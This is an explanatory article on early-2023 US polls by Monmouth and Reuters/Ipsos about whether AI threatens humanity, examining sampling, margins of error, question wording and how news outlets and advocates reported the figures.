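# US Polls of Early 2023 on AI as a Threat to Humanity: Monmouth and Reuters/Ipsos

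## Polls on AI as a danger before ChatGPT, and how to read them

Two polls in the first half of 2023 asked Americans whether artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity, and their results became the first widely quoted figures on the subject after the release of ChatGPT. Monmouth University interviewed 805 adults by telephone in January and found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, 61% agreed that AI could have uncontrollable effects harmful enough to risk humankind's future. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list maintained by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, includes both polls.

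OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, in November 2022 helps to explain the attention. That December, 26% of US adults had heard or read a lot about AI, and by the following August 33% had, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). (A topline lists a poll's exact questions and the percentage for every answer.) A few years earlier, *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) described a survey by the polling company Morning Consult in which 21% had heard nothing at all about AI and another 27% had not heard much.

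Pollsters had nonetheless been asking for years about AI as an existential threat, meaning a danger to humanity's survival. Between 2017 and 2019, their figures ranged from 12% to 57%. Much of that variation seems to come from how they posed the question, and some from whom they asked.

### Who answers, and how precise the result is

In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. A pollster who picks 10,000 addresses at random from a list of 100 million gives each household one chance in 10,000. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, often through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. The pollster then adjusts their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

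In 2021, researchers tested how much this matters for questions of fact. They gave the same questionnaire to three probability samples and three opt-in samples, almost 30,000 people in all, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability samples and 5.8 for the opt-in ones. With an error of that size, a true share of 50% would come out near 44% or 56% in an opt-in sample. The opt-in samples were more accurate on turnout in the 2020 election, coming within 3 points, while the probability samples overstated it by 8 or 9. No government record exists of how many people fear AI, so the comparison is only a rough guide for opinion questions.

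Some of the error in opt-in polls comes from people who click through a survey for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents, of whom 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station and 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. After he removed the 18% who failed at least one of four trap questions, the share answering "yes" that often dropped to 1%. Such respondents would probably also agree that AI endangers humanity, which makes them a particular problem for polls whose headline result is the share of people who agree.

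Pollsters use weighting to adjust a sample that differs from the population in a known way. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, questioned 1,535 adult internet users in May 2018 through Google Surveys. Brookings reported that men made up 53.8% of the sample but 47.9% of the target population. To correct for sex alone, each man's answer would count as 47.9/53.8, or about 0.89 of a person, and each woman's as about 1.13. In that survey 35% of men and 28% of women called AI a threat, so the correction would move the overall figure only from about 31.8% to 31.4%. Weighting can correct for traits the pollster has measured, but if people who volunteer for surveys are unusually keen on technology, or unusually gloomy about it, weights for sex, age and region will not remove the difference.

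The margin of error is the range around a result from a probability sample that allows for chance in who was picked. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, uses the example of a governor with 58% approval and a margin of 3 points: the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. "Probably" here usually means 95% confidence, so that about one such range in twenty will miss. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the margin is

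1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which comes to 3.1 points for 1,000 people and a share of 50%. Doubling the sample to 2,000 brings it down only to 2.2. A subgroup of 200 people has a margin of 6.9 points, and weighting usually widens all of these. A change between two separate polls also needs more room, because chance affects both of them. With 1,000 people in each, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points.

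This calculation depends on random selection. For opt-in samples, Ipsos reports a credibility interval, which looks the same ("plus or minus 3 points") but rests on a statistical model of how the volunteers relate to the public. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) uses the example of a poll that gives a politician a 47% favourable rating with an interval of 3 points. There is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 44% and 50% if the model is right. A wrong model can produce a narrow interval around a misleading estimate, and there is no easy way to check whether the model is right. Ipsos' reply, *Our Brave New World*, accepted AAPOR's statement as fair and presented the company's method as one possible approach among others. AAPOR also criticised probability polls, because so many of the people pollsters select now decline to take part. Neither kind of interval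 covers errors that come from the question itself.

### How answers become a headline

Many headline numbers are combined figures, made by adding answer categories together. When Brookings asked internet users how worried they were about AI in general, 12% chose "very" and 27% "somewhat". A newspaper could accurately report either that 39% were worried or that 12% were very worried. Monmouth's 55% is also a combined figure.

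Question format also matters. Agree-disagree questions, which ask respondents to accept or reject a statement, are open to acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and when an interviewer is present. It recommends offering a choice between alternative statements instead.

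The polling company YouGov measured the effect in Britain by randomly assigning people in one sample to different versions of a question about aid to Ukraine. When asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the government was not doing enough, 24% agreed. When offered a choice between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% picked "too little". The 7-point drop may slightly overstate acquiescence, because the second version also offered a middle answer. But YouGov chose Ukraine as a topic on which people already held firm views. Opinions about AI were presumably easier to sway in 2017, when almost half the public had heard little or nothing about it.

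Loaded wording can shift answers more than acquiescence does. In a separate YouGov experiment, 38% agreed with a statement that Britain should quit the European Convention on Human Rights to gain more control over its borders, while 20% chose withdrawal when the question gave no reason. In a January 2003 Pew poll, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned the possibility of thousands of US casualties.

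### Worry, possibility, probability and priority

Polls about AI and human survival measure at least four different things: whether people worry about the threat, whether they believe it is possible, how probable they think it is, and how high they rank it among other problems. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% can truthfully agree that AI *could* end humanity, but may not worry about it and may rank it well below inflation. Monmouth asked about worry, and the Reuters/Ipsos statement was about possibility, so the two figures could differ even if the same people had answered both.

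The polls of the late 2010s mixed these things freely. Besides those by Morning Consult and Brookings, two more are worth comparing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* covers the part of the survey about the long run. In April 2019, Scott Rasmussen asked American voters about AI as a threat to the human race. The result survives in Hot Air's *Poll* (2019), a commentary on a conservative website.

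| Pollster and date | What respondents judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, spring 2017 | Agree or disagree: AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% agree, 31% disagree | Scherer |
| Brookings, May 2018 | AI is a threat to human beings, or no threat | 32% threat, 24% no threat, 44% don't know or no answer | Brookings |
| GovAI, June 2018 | Expected long-run impact on humanity of high-level machine intelligence | 12% "extremely bad", possibly extinction; 22% bad on balance; 26% good or extremely good | GovAI |
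| Scott Rasmussen, April 2019 | Whether AI is a threat to the human race | 57% at least somewhat of a threat, 43% not | Hot Air |

Morning Consult's 50% is the most dramatic of these results and probably the weakest. Taken literally, "greatest" ranks AI above nuclear war and every other threat. Yet *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* (2017) reports that only 38% of the same 2,200 adults called AI unsafe, while 41% called it safe. At least 12% of the sample must therefore have agreed that AI is the greatest threat to humanity's existence without calling it unsafe. Acquiescence is one likely reason. Removing an effect as large as the one in YouGov's Ukraine experiment would lower the share to about 43%, which is still large. Morning Consult's own article led with a different conclusion, that Americans feared AI outpacing humans less than they feared robots performing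 surgery.

The gap between Brookings's 32% and Rasmussen's 57% depends heavily on the people who gave no opinion. Among the 56% of Brookings respondents who chose a side, 57% said threat and 43% said no threat, exactly Rasmussen's split. The match is partly luck, because Brookings polled internet users and Rasmussen polled voters, and Rasmussen's figure includes people who saw AI as only "somewhat" of a threat. Still, making "don't know" easy to choose can nearly halve the headline figure even if the balance of opinion stays the same.

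GovAI's 12% comes from a narrower question. The researchers asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human, and then to pick the outcome they expected for humanity. The worst option combined "extremely bad" with possible extinction, so some who chose it may have had a lesser disaster in mind. The 12% is also the share of respondents who picked that option, not an estimate of the danger. If every respondent had thought extinction 10% likely and a good outcome 90% likely, presumably nobody would have picked the worst option. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers instead gave a probability for each outcome. On average they assigned 9% to an extremely bad result and 27% to an extremely good one, and they were more hopeful overall than the public.

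The same GovAI survey and Morning Consult's gave opposite results on the priority of AI risk. GovAI's respondents rated a random selection from 15 global risks for likelihood and impact over the next ten years, and *General attitudes toward AI* places harm from AI among the less likely and less severe. The researchers suggested that the average American might not regard AI as a substantial global risk, or that people might have serious fears but for a later date. The second explanation fits better with the 12%, but respondents also gave a median 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive within ten years, which makes it harder to attribute the low ratings to fears about a later date.

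Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in another part of the survey. Respondents rated an AI failure that could kill at least a tenth of humanity as less important to manage than AI systems that might physically harm individual users. Zhang and Dafoe inferred that respondents had discounted the larger disaster because they thought it unlikely. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means a low ranking does not show that people consider a threat impossible.

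The public's probability estimates also call for caution. Taken at face value, GovAI's averages implied that about eight of the 15 global risks would occur within a decade, each significantly harming at least a tenth of the world's population. The researchers suspected that many respondents had defaulted to the middle of the scale, and advised against reading the numbers literally.

Some people also feared AI even though they approved of it. The *Stevens TechPulse Report* (2021), a Morning Consult poll for Stevens Institute of Technology, a New Jersey university, found that 48% of respondents thought the positives of wider AI use outweighed the negatives, while 29% thought the opposite. According to AI Impacts' summary, 67% of the same sample were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable.

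Reading these results as a trend would be a mistake, because nothing in the technology between 2017 and 2019 would explain a fall from 50% to 12% and a rebound to 57%. Comparing results over time is much safer when a pollster repeats its own question. Monmouth University could do this in 2023 because it had already asked about the threat for *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

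## February 2023: the Monmouth poll and who cited it

Monmouth's interviewers put the 2015 question to a new sample of 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023, and the results came out on 15 February in Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023). (The university closed the institute in 2025.)

ChatGPT was two months old when Monmouth ran the poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of it or of similar products. The poll came before that spring's warnings about AI and extinction, which became the best known. An open letter in March called for a pause in some AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google at the start of May. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, then published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The statement's signatories included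 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

### How precise the 55% is

The Monmouth University Polling Institute drew its probability sample from three sources. It reached 569 respondents through random dialling, 152 through a list, and 84 through a panel of people who had taken part in its earlier polls. It conducted all the interviews in English and weighted the answers by region, age, education, gender and race.

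Monmouth reported a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points for its poll of 805 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of only 3.5 points. Monmouth's margin is larger because some respondents counted for more than others, which makes a poll less precise. This loss of precision is called the design effect. A simple random sample of about 296 people would have the same 5.7-point margin.

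The range around 55% therefore runs from about 49% to 61%, so most American adults were probably worried, though this isn't certain. If exactly half had been worried, a poll like this one would still have shown 55% or more about 4% of the time.

### The rise since 2015

In both years, interviewers asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The 2015 interviews took place between 30 March and 2 April.

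| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% | +9 |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% | +2 |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% | −11 |
| Don't know (if volunteered) | 1% | 0% | −1 |
| People interviewed | 1,005 | 805 | |

The share who were "very" or "somewhat" worried rose from 44% to 55%, and 9 of those 11 points came from "very worried". Monmouth interviewed different people each time, so the polls cannot show how individuals' views changed. Many smaller moves could produce the same totals without anyone going straight from indifference to alarm. For example, 11% of the public could have moved from "not at all" to "not too" worried, another 11% from "not too" to "somewhat", and 9% from "somewhat" to "very".

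The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The stated margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so the margin on the difference between the two polls is √(5.7² + 3.1²), or about 6.5 points. However, Monmouth did not adjust the 2015 margin for the sample's design. If the earlier sample lost as much precision as the later one, its margin was about 5.1 points, and the margin on the difference was about 7.6. The 11-point rise is larger than either figure. The 9-point rise in "very worried" is also larger than its margin, which is about 6 points with the same adjustment.

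A change in method could still have contributed. In 2015, 70% of respondents were on landlines, compared with 35% in 2023. Weighting should correct for the most obvious differences between the two groups, such as age, but perhaps not for all of them.

The two polls were taken eight years apart, so they cannot show whether worry rose before or after ChatGPT's release. Their other results give some reason to doubt that publicity was the main cause of the rise. In both polls, people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. In 2015, the share who were worried was 44% among those who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. The share who had heard a lot almost tripled, from 12% to 35%, but that increase would not by itself have raised worry much.

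The age groups point the same way, more weakly:

| Age | Worried, 2015 | Worried, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 42% | 46% |
| 35 to 54 | 43% | 55% |
| 55 and over | 49% | 61% |

Worry rose least among adults under 35, even though their awareness of AI rose most. In 2023, 45% of them had heard a lot about it, up from 12%. But the age groups are small. If the design effect was similar across ages, the 2023 margin of error for under-35s was about 11 points, so their smaller rise could easily be due to chance. Even the 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in 2023 is only slightly larger than the roughly 14 points that chance might produce.

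Education divided people more sharply in 2015, when 54% of those with no more than a high school education were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. A poll with too many graduates would therefore have understated worry, which is one reason it matters that Monmouth weighted both samples by education.

### General views of AI barely moved

While worry about human survival rose, opinions on AI's effects on jobs, the economy and quality of life barely changed. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who expected them to harm quality of life went from 54% to 56%. Both changes are too small to be meaningful given the margins of error.

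Monmouth also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm to society, a question that another pollster, Cambridge Reports, had used in 1987.

| Expected effect on society | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| About equal | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |

Optimism had declined since 1987, which describes the change more accurately than Monmouth's statement that the public had become more pessimistic. The 1987 figures omit 12% of people, who presumably had no opinion. Among the rest, 44% expected more harm than good, compared with 43% of those who gave an opinion in 2023. The optimists' share fell by more than half, and the share giving the middle answer rose.

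These levels depend heavily on how a pollster asks the question. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in surveys and studies, and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 48% of adults expected more good than harm and 19% expected an even balance, compared with 9% and 46% in Monmouth's poll. Opinion could hardly have changed that much in under three months. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm, which let people lean slightly one way instead of choosing the middle. Its online respondents may also have been more comfortable with technology in ways that the adjustment missed.

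Another possible reason is Monmouth's definition of AI. Early in the AI questions, interviewers described it as the ability of machines to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". In the AI Impacts post *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, Stein-Perlman (2023) suggested that this "relatively scary" definition might explain why Monmouth's results were more negative than other surveys'. Rethink Priorities likewise thought it might lead people to imagine something hostile. The definition could well have pushed up the 55%, but it cannot explain the rise since 2015, when Monmouth used the same wording.

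In 2023 Monmouth added a question about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Overall, 55% were in favour and 41% opposed. Support came from 70% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 36% of Republicans. It was highest among adults under 35, at 76%, compared with slightly less than half of older adults. Adults under 35 were also the least worried about human survival, so fear of extinction was probably not the main reason for supporting a regulator. Patrick Murray, the institute's director, said that some people seemed to view AI as "a public health matter" too. But the comparison with the FDA came from the question, so the answers are weak evidence that people think of AI in that way.

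### What people heard before the worry question

Monmouth asked the worry question late in the AI part of the interview. By then respondents had judged AI's effects on society, jobs and quality of life, and answered questions about ChatGPT, AI-written news articles and cheating at school. They had also rated six possible uses of AI, including armed drones that choose which buildings to attack, and given their view on a regulator. Earlier questions can influence later answers. Hearing about possible harms could make a threat to humanity seem more plausible, and the 55% figure might have been lower if Monmouth had asked about the threat first.

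The 2015 poll asked the shared questions, including one on armed drones, in the same order, so their effect on worry should have been similar in both years. The 2023 poll added questions on ChatGPT, news, cheating, facial recognition and the regulator, which could have added to the rise in worry. Answers on society, jobs and quality of life stayed flat, but this is not evidence against such an effect, because respondents gave those answers before hearing any of the new questions.

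The questions about uses of AI are a better test, because they came after the ones on ChatGPT, news and cheating. If those topics had made people more negative about AI, support should have fallen for every use. Between 2015 and 2023, support fell from 40% to 34% for armed drones, but rose from 29% to 35% for self-driving delivery trucks, from 35% to 38% for machines overseeing nuclear plant safety, and from 31% to 33% for robotic nurses. Support for using AI in dangerous jobs such as coal mining barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

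That leaves the regulator question, which came immediately before the one on worry, and the new item on facial recognition. The regulator question compared AI with drugs that need official approval, which may have made AI sound more dangerous to some people. This alone seems unlikely to have shifted the result by 11 points, but only an experiment that varied the question order could measure the effect.

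### How others used the figure

Monmouth gave the 55% figure little prominence, placing it in the sixth paragraph of the release, after the results on awareness, ChatGPT and AI's overall effect on society. The opening paragraph describes opinion about AI's impact as "largely unchanged, with a few exceptions", and worry about human survival was one of the exceptions.

Some news outlets followed that emphasis. The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing* reported the rise in worry further down the article. NJB Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns, Poll Finds* reprinted most of the release nearly word for word under a subheading about cheating. In South Korea, Kwak's *Only 1 in 10 Americans Say "AI Will Be Beneficial"* put the threat in its headline, which continued with the claim that 55% "Believe It Will Threaten Humanity Eventually". The article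 correctly described the 55% as concerned that AI could pose a risk, but left out the increase since 2015.

The day after the release, Stein-Perlman wrote that 55% "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat". This also misstates the question, but it is a much smaller error than Kwak's headline. People who were worried that AI could threaten humanity presumably thought it possible, and so, probably, did some of the 28% who were "not too worried". The share who believed that AI *could* pose such a threat may therefore have been higher than 55%. The poll did not measure how many believed that it *would*. AI Impacts's running list of surveys has a more careful summary, "55% worried, 44% not worried".

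The same slip recurred with a July 2023 poll that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution on AI. The poll asked voters how concerned they were about a "threat to the existence of the human race". AI Impacts records that 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* added these figures together and reported that 76% "thought" AI could eventually pose the threat.

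Stein-Perlman argued that the public was already worried about AI and in favour of regulation. For people who wanted governments to act on AI safety, he concluded, the main challenge was to help the relevant people understand the problem and take good actions, rather than to make the public care. This conclusion may have been hasty. In its April survey, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. The organisation warned that people may express concern about AI when a pollster raises it but otherwise think little about it. Such people might accept regulation without pressing for it or voting on it.

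There is little sign that officials used the 55% worry figure in early 2023. The Hill connected the poll with Representative Ted Lieu of California, who had proposed a separate federal agency for AI in a *New York Times* article that January. But it cited a different result from the poll, the 55% who favoured a regulator.

Later pollsters borrowed from the survey too. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question about a regulator and found 70% in favour. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, credits Monmouth for a question on how much people had heard about AI. In that survey 30% had heard "a lot", compared with 35% in Monmouth's, despite two more years of news about AI. This is probably because the newer version added the answer "some", which 39% chose.

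## May 2023: the Reuters/Ipsos poll, its headlines and its use by campaigners

Three months after Monmouth's release, Reuters published a higher figure from a much larger poll. Ipsos (2023) ran the survey for Reuters, questioning 4,415 adults online between 9 and 15 May. Only five of the 39 items in the topline results dealt with AI. Most of the others were about the 2024 presidential election or the debt ceiling, the legal limit on US government borrowing.

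The poll used an opt-in sample. Ipsos recruited people from its own online panel, from other companies' panels and through "river" sampling, which recruits volunteers while they browse the web. It then weighted the answers by gender, age, race, region, education and party. Ipsos notes that margins of error do not apply to such a poll and gives a credibility interval of 1.8 percentage points instead.

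The topline also gives a wider interval, 3.3 points, to allow for the precision lost through weighting. This figure looks like a mistake. Ipsos puts the design effect at 1.5, which by the usual formula would widen the interval by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, from 1.8 points to 2.2. Adding 1.5 to 1.8 instead gives 3.3. The slip matters little, since 61% is a clear majority with any of these intervals. Even an error of 6 points, about the average Pew found for opt-in samples on factual questions, would leave 55%. The wording of the question is a more serious concern.

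### What 61% agreed with

The statement began with "the uncontrollable effects of artificial intelligence (AI)", and respondents judged whether these "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind". It was the third of four statements about AI in the topline. The totals below are Ipsos's own, and some differ by a point from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Statement (shortened) | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Don't know | Total agree |
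|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately can't control | 30% | 37% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 67% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 22% | 29% | 21% | 8% | 19% | 52% |
| AI's uncontrollable effects could be so harmful that they may risk humankind's future | 26% | 35% | 15% | 7% | 17% | 61% |
| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty | 32% | 31% | 13% | 7% | 17% | 62% |

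More than half of the 61% who agreed with the statement agreed only "somewhat". The statement is also hedged with "could" and "may", and it does not mention extinction. Some respondents may have counted mass unemployment or the end of democracy as a risk to humankind's future.

The statement also presupposes that AI has uncontrollable effects. Someone who expects engineers to keep AI under control has no obvious way to say so. Disagreeing could mean that the effects are controllable, or that they are uncontrollable but not so harmful. This probably didn't distort the result much, because only 18% rejected the separate statement that AI's consequences would be beyond people's control.

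While 61% agreed that AI may risk humankind's future, fewer people (52%) agreed that it is bad for humanity. At least 9% of the sample must therefore have agreed with the first statement but not the second, which is reasonable for people who see a catastrophe as possible but don't expect one. This makes the 52% a better guide than the 61% to how many Americans had a negative view of AI overall, although it measures something broader than fear for human survival.

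All four statements were critical of AI or of companies that use it, so acquiescence would have pushed every total in the same direction. The debt-ceiling questions suggest that this was a problem in the survey. One statement was that Congress should refuse to raise the ceiling without a deal to cut spending substantially, and another was that Congress should raise it without conditions. These views contradict each other, yet 51% agreed with the first and 49% with the second, while only 27% and 28% disagreed. The two shares who agreed add up to 110% among Democrats and 108% among Republicans, so at least roughly 10% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans agreed with both.

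Respondents did not agree with every statement, however. Only 29% agreed that the debt-ceiling issue was overblown, and 47% disagreed. Acquiescence may have added several points to the 61%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 39-point gap between agreement and disagreement.

Ipsos listed "don't know" among the answers, and 17% chose it, which kept down the share who agreed. Monmouth's interviewers recorded that answer only if people volunteered it, and almost nobody did. Among those who gave Ipsos an opinion, 73% agreed.

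### Differences by party, vote and religion

Republicans were more likely to agree (67%) than independents (60%) or Democrats (59%). The 8-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is about twice what chance would produce, according to Ipsos's intervals for the two groups. Reuters also reported that 70% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. The topline does not include these figures.

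Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call AI bad for humanity (58% vs. 49%) and to be concerned about its increased use (75% vs. 69%). But fewer Republicans (57%) than Democrats (70%) supported penalising companies that replace workers with AI. Monmouth had found a similar divide over a federal regulator. People who are more alarmed about AI do not necessarily want more government action on it, especially if they distrust government intervention in general.

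In its breakdown by religion, Reuters gave only the share who strongly agreed, which was 32% among evangelical Christians and 24% among non-evangelical Christians. Only the evangelical share was above the 26% for all respondents.

### The Reuters story and the questionnaire

Ipsos put AI last in its own release, dated 16 May, after the presidential race and the debt ceiling. Some news coverage also put other topics ahead of AI. KSL, for example, ran a Reuters story about the debt-ceiling results under the headline *3 in 4 Americans worry debt-ceiling default could hurt them*.

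Reuters published a separate story on the AI results on 17 May. The day before, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to the Senate about possible misuse of AI and asked for regulation. The timing helped make the poll newsworthy, but the testimony could not have influenced the answers, because Ipsos had finished interviewing on 15 May.

Reuters' headline, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), omitted the hedges. The article opened more carefully, reporting that 61% believed AI "could threaten" civilisation, but later described this as a belief that AI "poses risks to humanity". Ipsos had also been careless, replacing "may risk" with "would risk" in its release, and AI Impacts copied that version into its list of surveys.

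Reuters also wrote that Americans who "foresee adverse outcomes from AI" outnumbered those who don't by three to one. The ratio comes from the 61% who agreed with the statement and the 22% who disagreed, but agreeing that something could happen is not the same as foreseeing it. The question of whether AI is bad for humanity is closer to what Reuters described, and there the ratio was 52% to 29%, less than two to one.

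The story's other main claim was that crime and the economy "rank higher" than AI among Americans' everyday concerns. As evidence, Reuters cited two figures that are not comparable with the AI results: 77% supported increasing police funding, and 82% were worried about the risk of a recession.

The 82% came from a hypothetical question. Ipsos asked how concerned people would be about a recession if Congress and the White House failed to reach a deal and the government defaulted on its debt. Ipsos's release made this condition clear, but Reuters left it out. Someone who thought a default very unlikely could still answer "very concerned". A comparable question about AI would have asked how worried people would be about human survival if AI escaped human control.

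In the poll, 77% of respondents said they were more likely to support a presidential candidate who wanted to increase police funding to fight crime. They had to choose between "more likely" and "less likely", with no neutral or "don't know" option. In the same format, 65% were more likely to support a candidate who backed stricter gun laws, and 55% one who backed a wall on the Mexican border. The questions measured whether people liked each policy, but not how important they thought the issue was.

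Ipsos did ask about AI and several other issues in the same way. Respondents rated how concerned they were about each of five subjects:

| Subject | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 presidential election | 41% | 73% |
| A possible US default | 34% | 69% |
| The increased use of AI | 33% | 68% |
| Gun violence harming the respondent or their family | 34% | 66% |
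| A possible surge in immigration | 36% | 65% |

AI ranked third in total concern, one point behind a default and two points ahead of gun violence. A default was the listed subject closest to an economic issue, and gun violence was the closest to crime. AI ranked last in the share who were "very concerned", but it was only 3 points behind immigration, which ranked second. Apart from the election, the subjects were nearly level. Reuters's claim that crime and the economy ranked higher therefore has little support in this survey.

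The poll also doesn't show that Americans cared about AI as much as about the economy, because respondents rated each of the five subjects separately and could express concern about all of them. If they had been asked to choose the most important problem, AI might have come far down the list.

### How other outlets retold it

Most outlets seem to have worked from the Reuters story and not from the questionnaire. Ars Technica's *Poll: 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity's future* (2023) acknowledged that its reporters did not have access to the methodology or the raw results when they published. It added that "AI" means different things to different people, and that it was unclear whether the poll had drawn any distinctions. The poll had not, since the AI questions in the topline contain no definition. Monmouth's definition may have made AI sound threatening, but it gave respondents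 the same thing to judge.

Several reports overstated the public's certainty. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* (2023) reported that 61% "believed AI is a threat". Business Insider wrote that 61% believed AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", and that nearly three times as many people held this view as "disagreed with the statement". The statement did not contain the phrase "existential threat", though readers would assume it did. The article also named Christians and Trump supporters as the most concerned, but non-evangelical Christians were slightly less likely than respondents overall to agree strongly.

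According to the Washington Examiner's *Majority sees artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, new poll shows*, most Americans were "convinced" that AI could threaten civilisation. That is a strong word, since most of them agreed only somewhat. The newspaper also presented the answers on police funding as people's "priority", which extends Reuters's misreading.

TechSpot, a technology website, reported that "over two-thirds (61%)" of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, but 61% is less than two-thirds. The phrase evidently came from the start of the Reuters story, where "more than two-thirds" referred to the 68% who were concerned about AI's increased use.

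HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* added the 17% who didn't know to the 61% who agreed, and concluded that 78% either saw AI as a potential threat or were "not willing to say otherwise". The sum is right, but the same method would show that 39% either rejected the statement or were not willing to endorse it.

### Campaigners, their critics and later citations

The first advocate to use the result was Landon Klein, who was quoted in the Reuters story. Klein was director of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the March open letter calling for a six-month pause. He found it "telling" that so many Americans were worried about AI's negative effects. He compared the moment to the beginning of the nuclear era and argued that public perception was "consistent with the need to take action".

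Klein described public opinion fairly, since 68% were concerned about the increased use of AI, and "consistent with" is a modest claim. But the poll was weak evidence for the pause in research his organisation wanted, because the only policy Ipsos asked about was a penalty for companies that replace workers. YouGov's polls in April would have been better evidence. AI Impacts records that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development after reading a message in favour of it, and 58% did in a follow-up with modified questions.

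Reuters also quoted two computer scientists with ties to the industry. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor who founded Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, called the concerns "very legitimate" but said the debate overlooked the reason for developing AI. He said it would improve people's quality of life and make them more competent and efficient. Ion Stoica, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, argued that uses such as drug discovery were less visible than ChatGPT. He added that Americans might not realise how much AI they already used at home and at work.

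Neither man disputed the 61%. They complained that the public saw the dangers more clearly than the benefits, but Ipsos's questions could not test this because none mentioned a benefit. If Stoica was right, we might expect people who know more about AI to worry less. Monmouth's results give this little support, since people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as everyone else. However, people who have heard a lot about AI in the news may not know where they already use it.

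Critics of the AI industry raised a different objection. Ars Technica set the poll beside the views of Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a widely cited critical paper on language models. They agreed that AI systems can do harm but considered the fear of an apocalypse misguided, and wanted attention to go to transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. A poll can't settle which dangers are real, but their argument does suggest another reason for caution about the 61%, because a respondent worried about present-day harms might also agree with a broad statement about humankind's future.

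The Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, would have been an obvious place to use either poll. Two written statements for a late 2023 meeting on "doomsday scenarios", from opposite sides of the debate, mention neither. Bourgon (2023), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, argued that building smarter-than-human AI before working out how to control it would most likely end in human extinction. He relied on technical arguments and on remarks by Geoffrey Hinton. Omaar (2023), for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared such fears with the earlier worry that a particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

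Two statements are too few to show how often the figures came up in Congress. But it makes sense that witnesses arguing over whether AI could destroy humanity would not cite polls, which can indicate whether voters would support action but not whether the danger is real.

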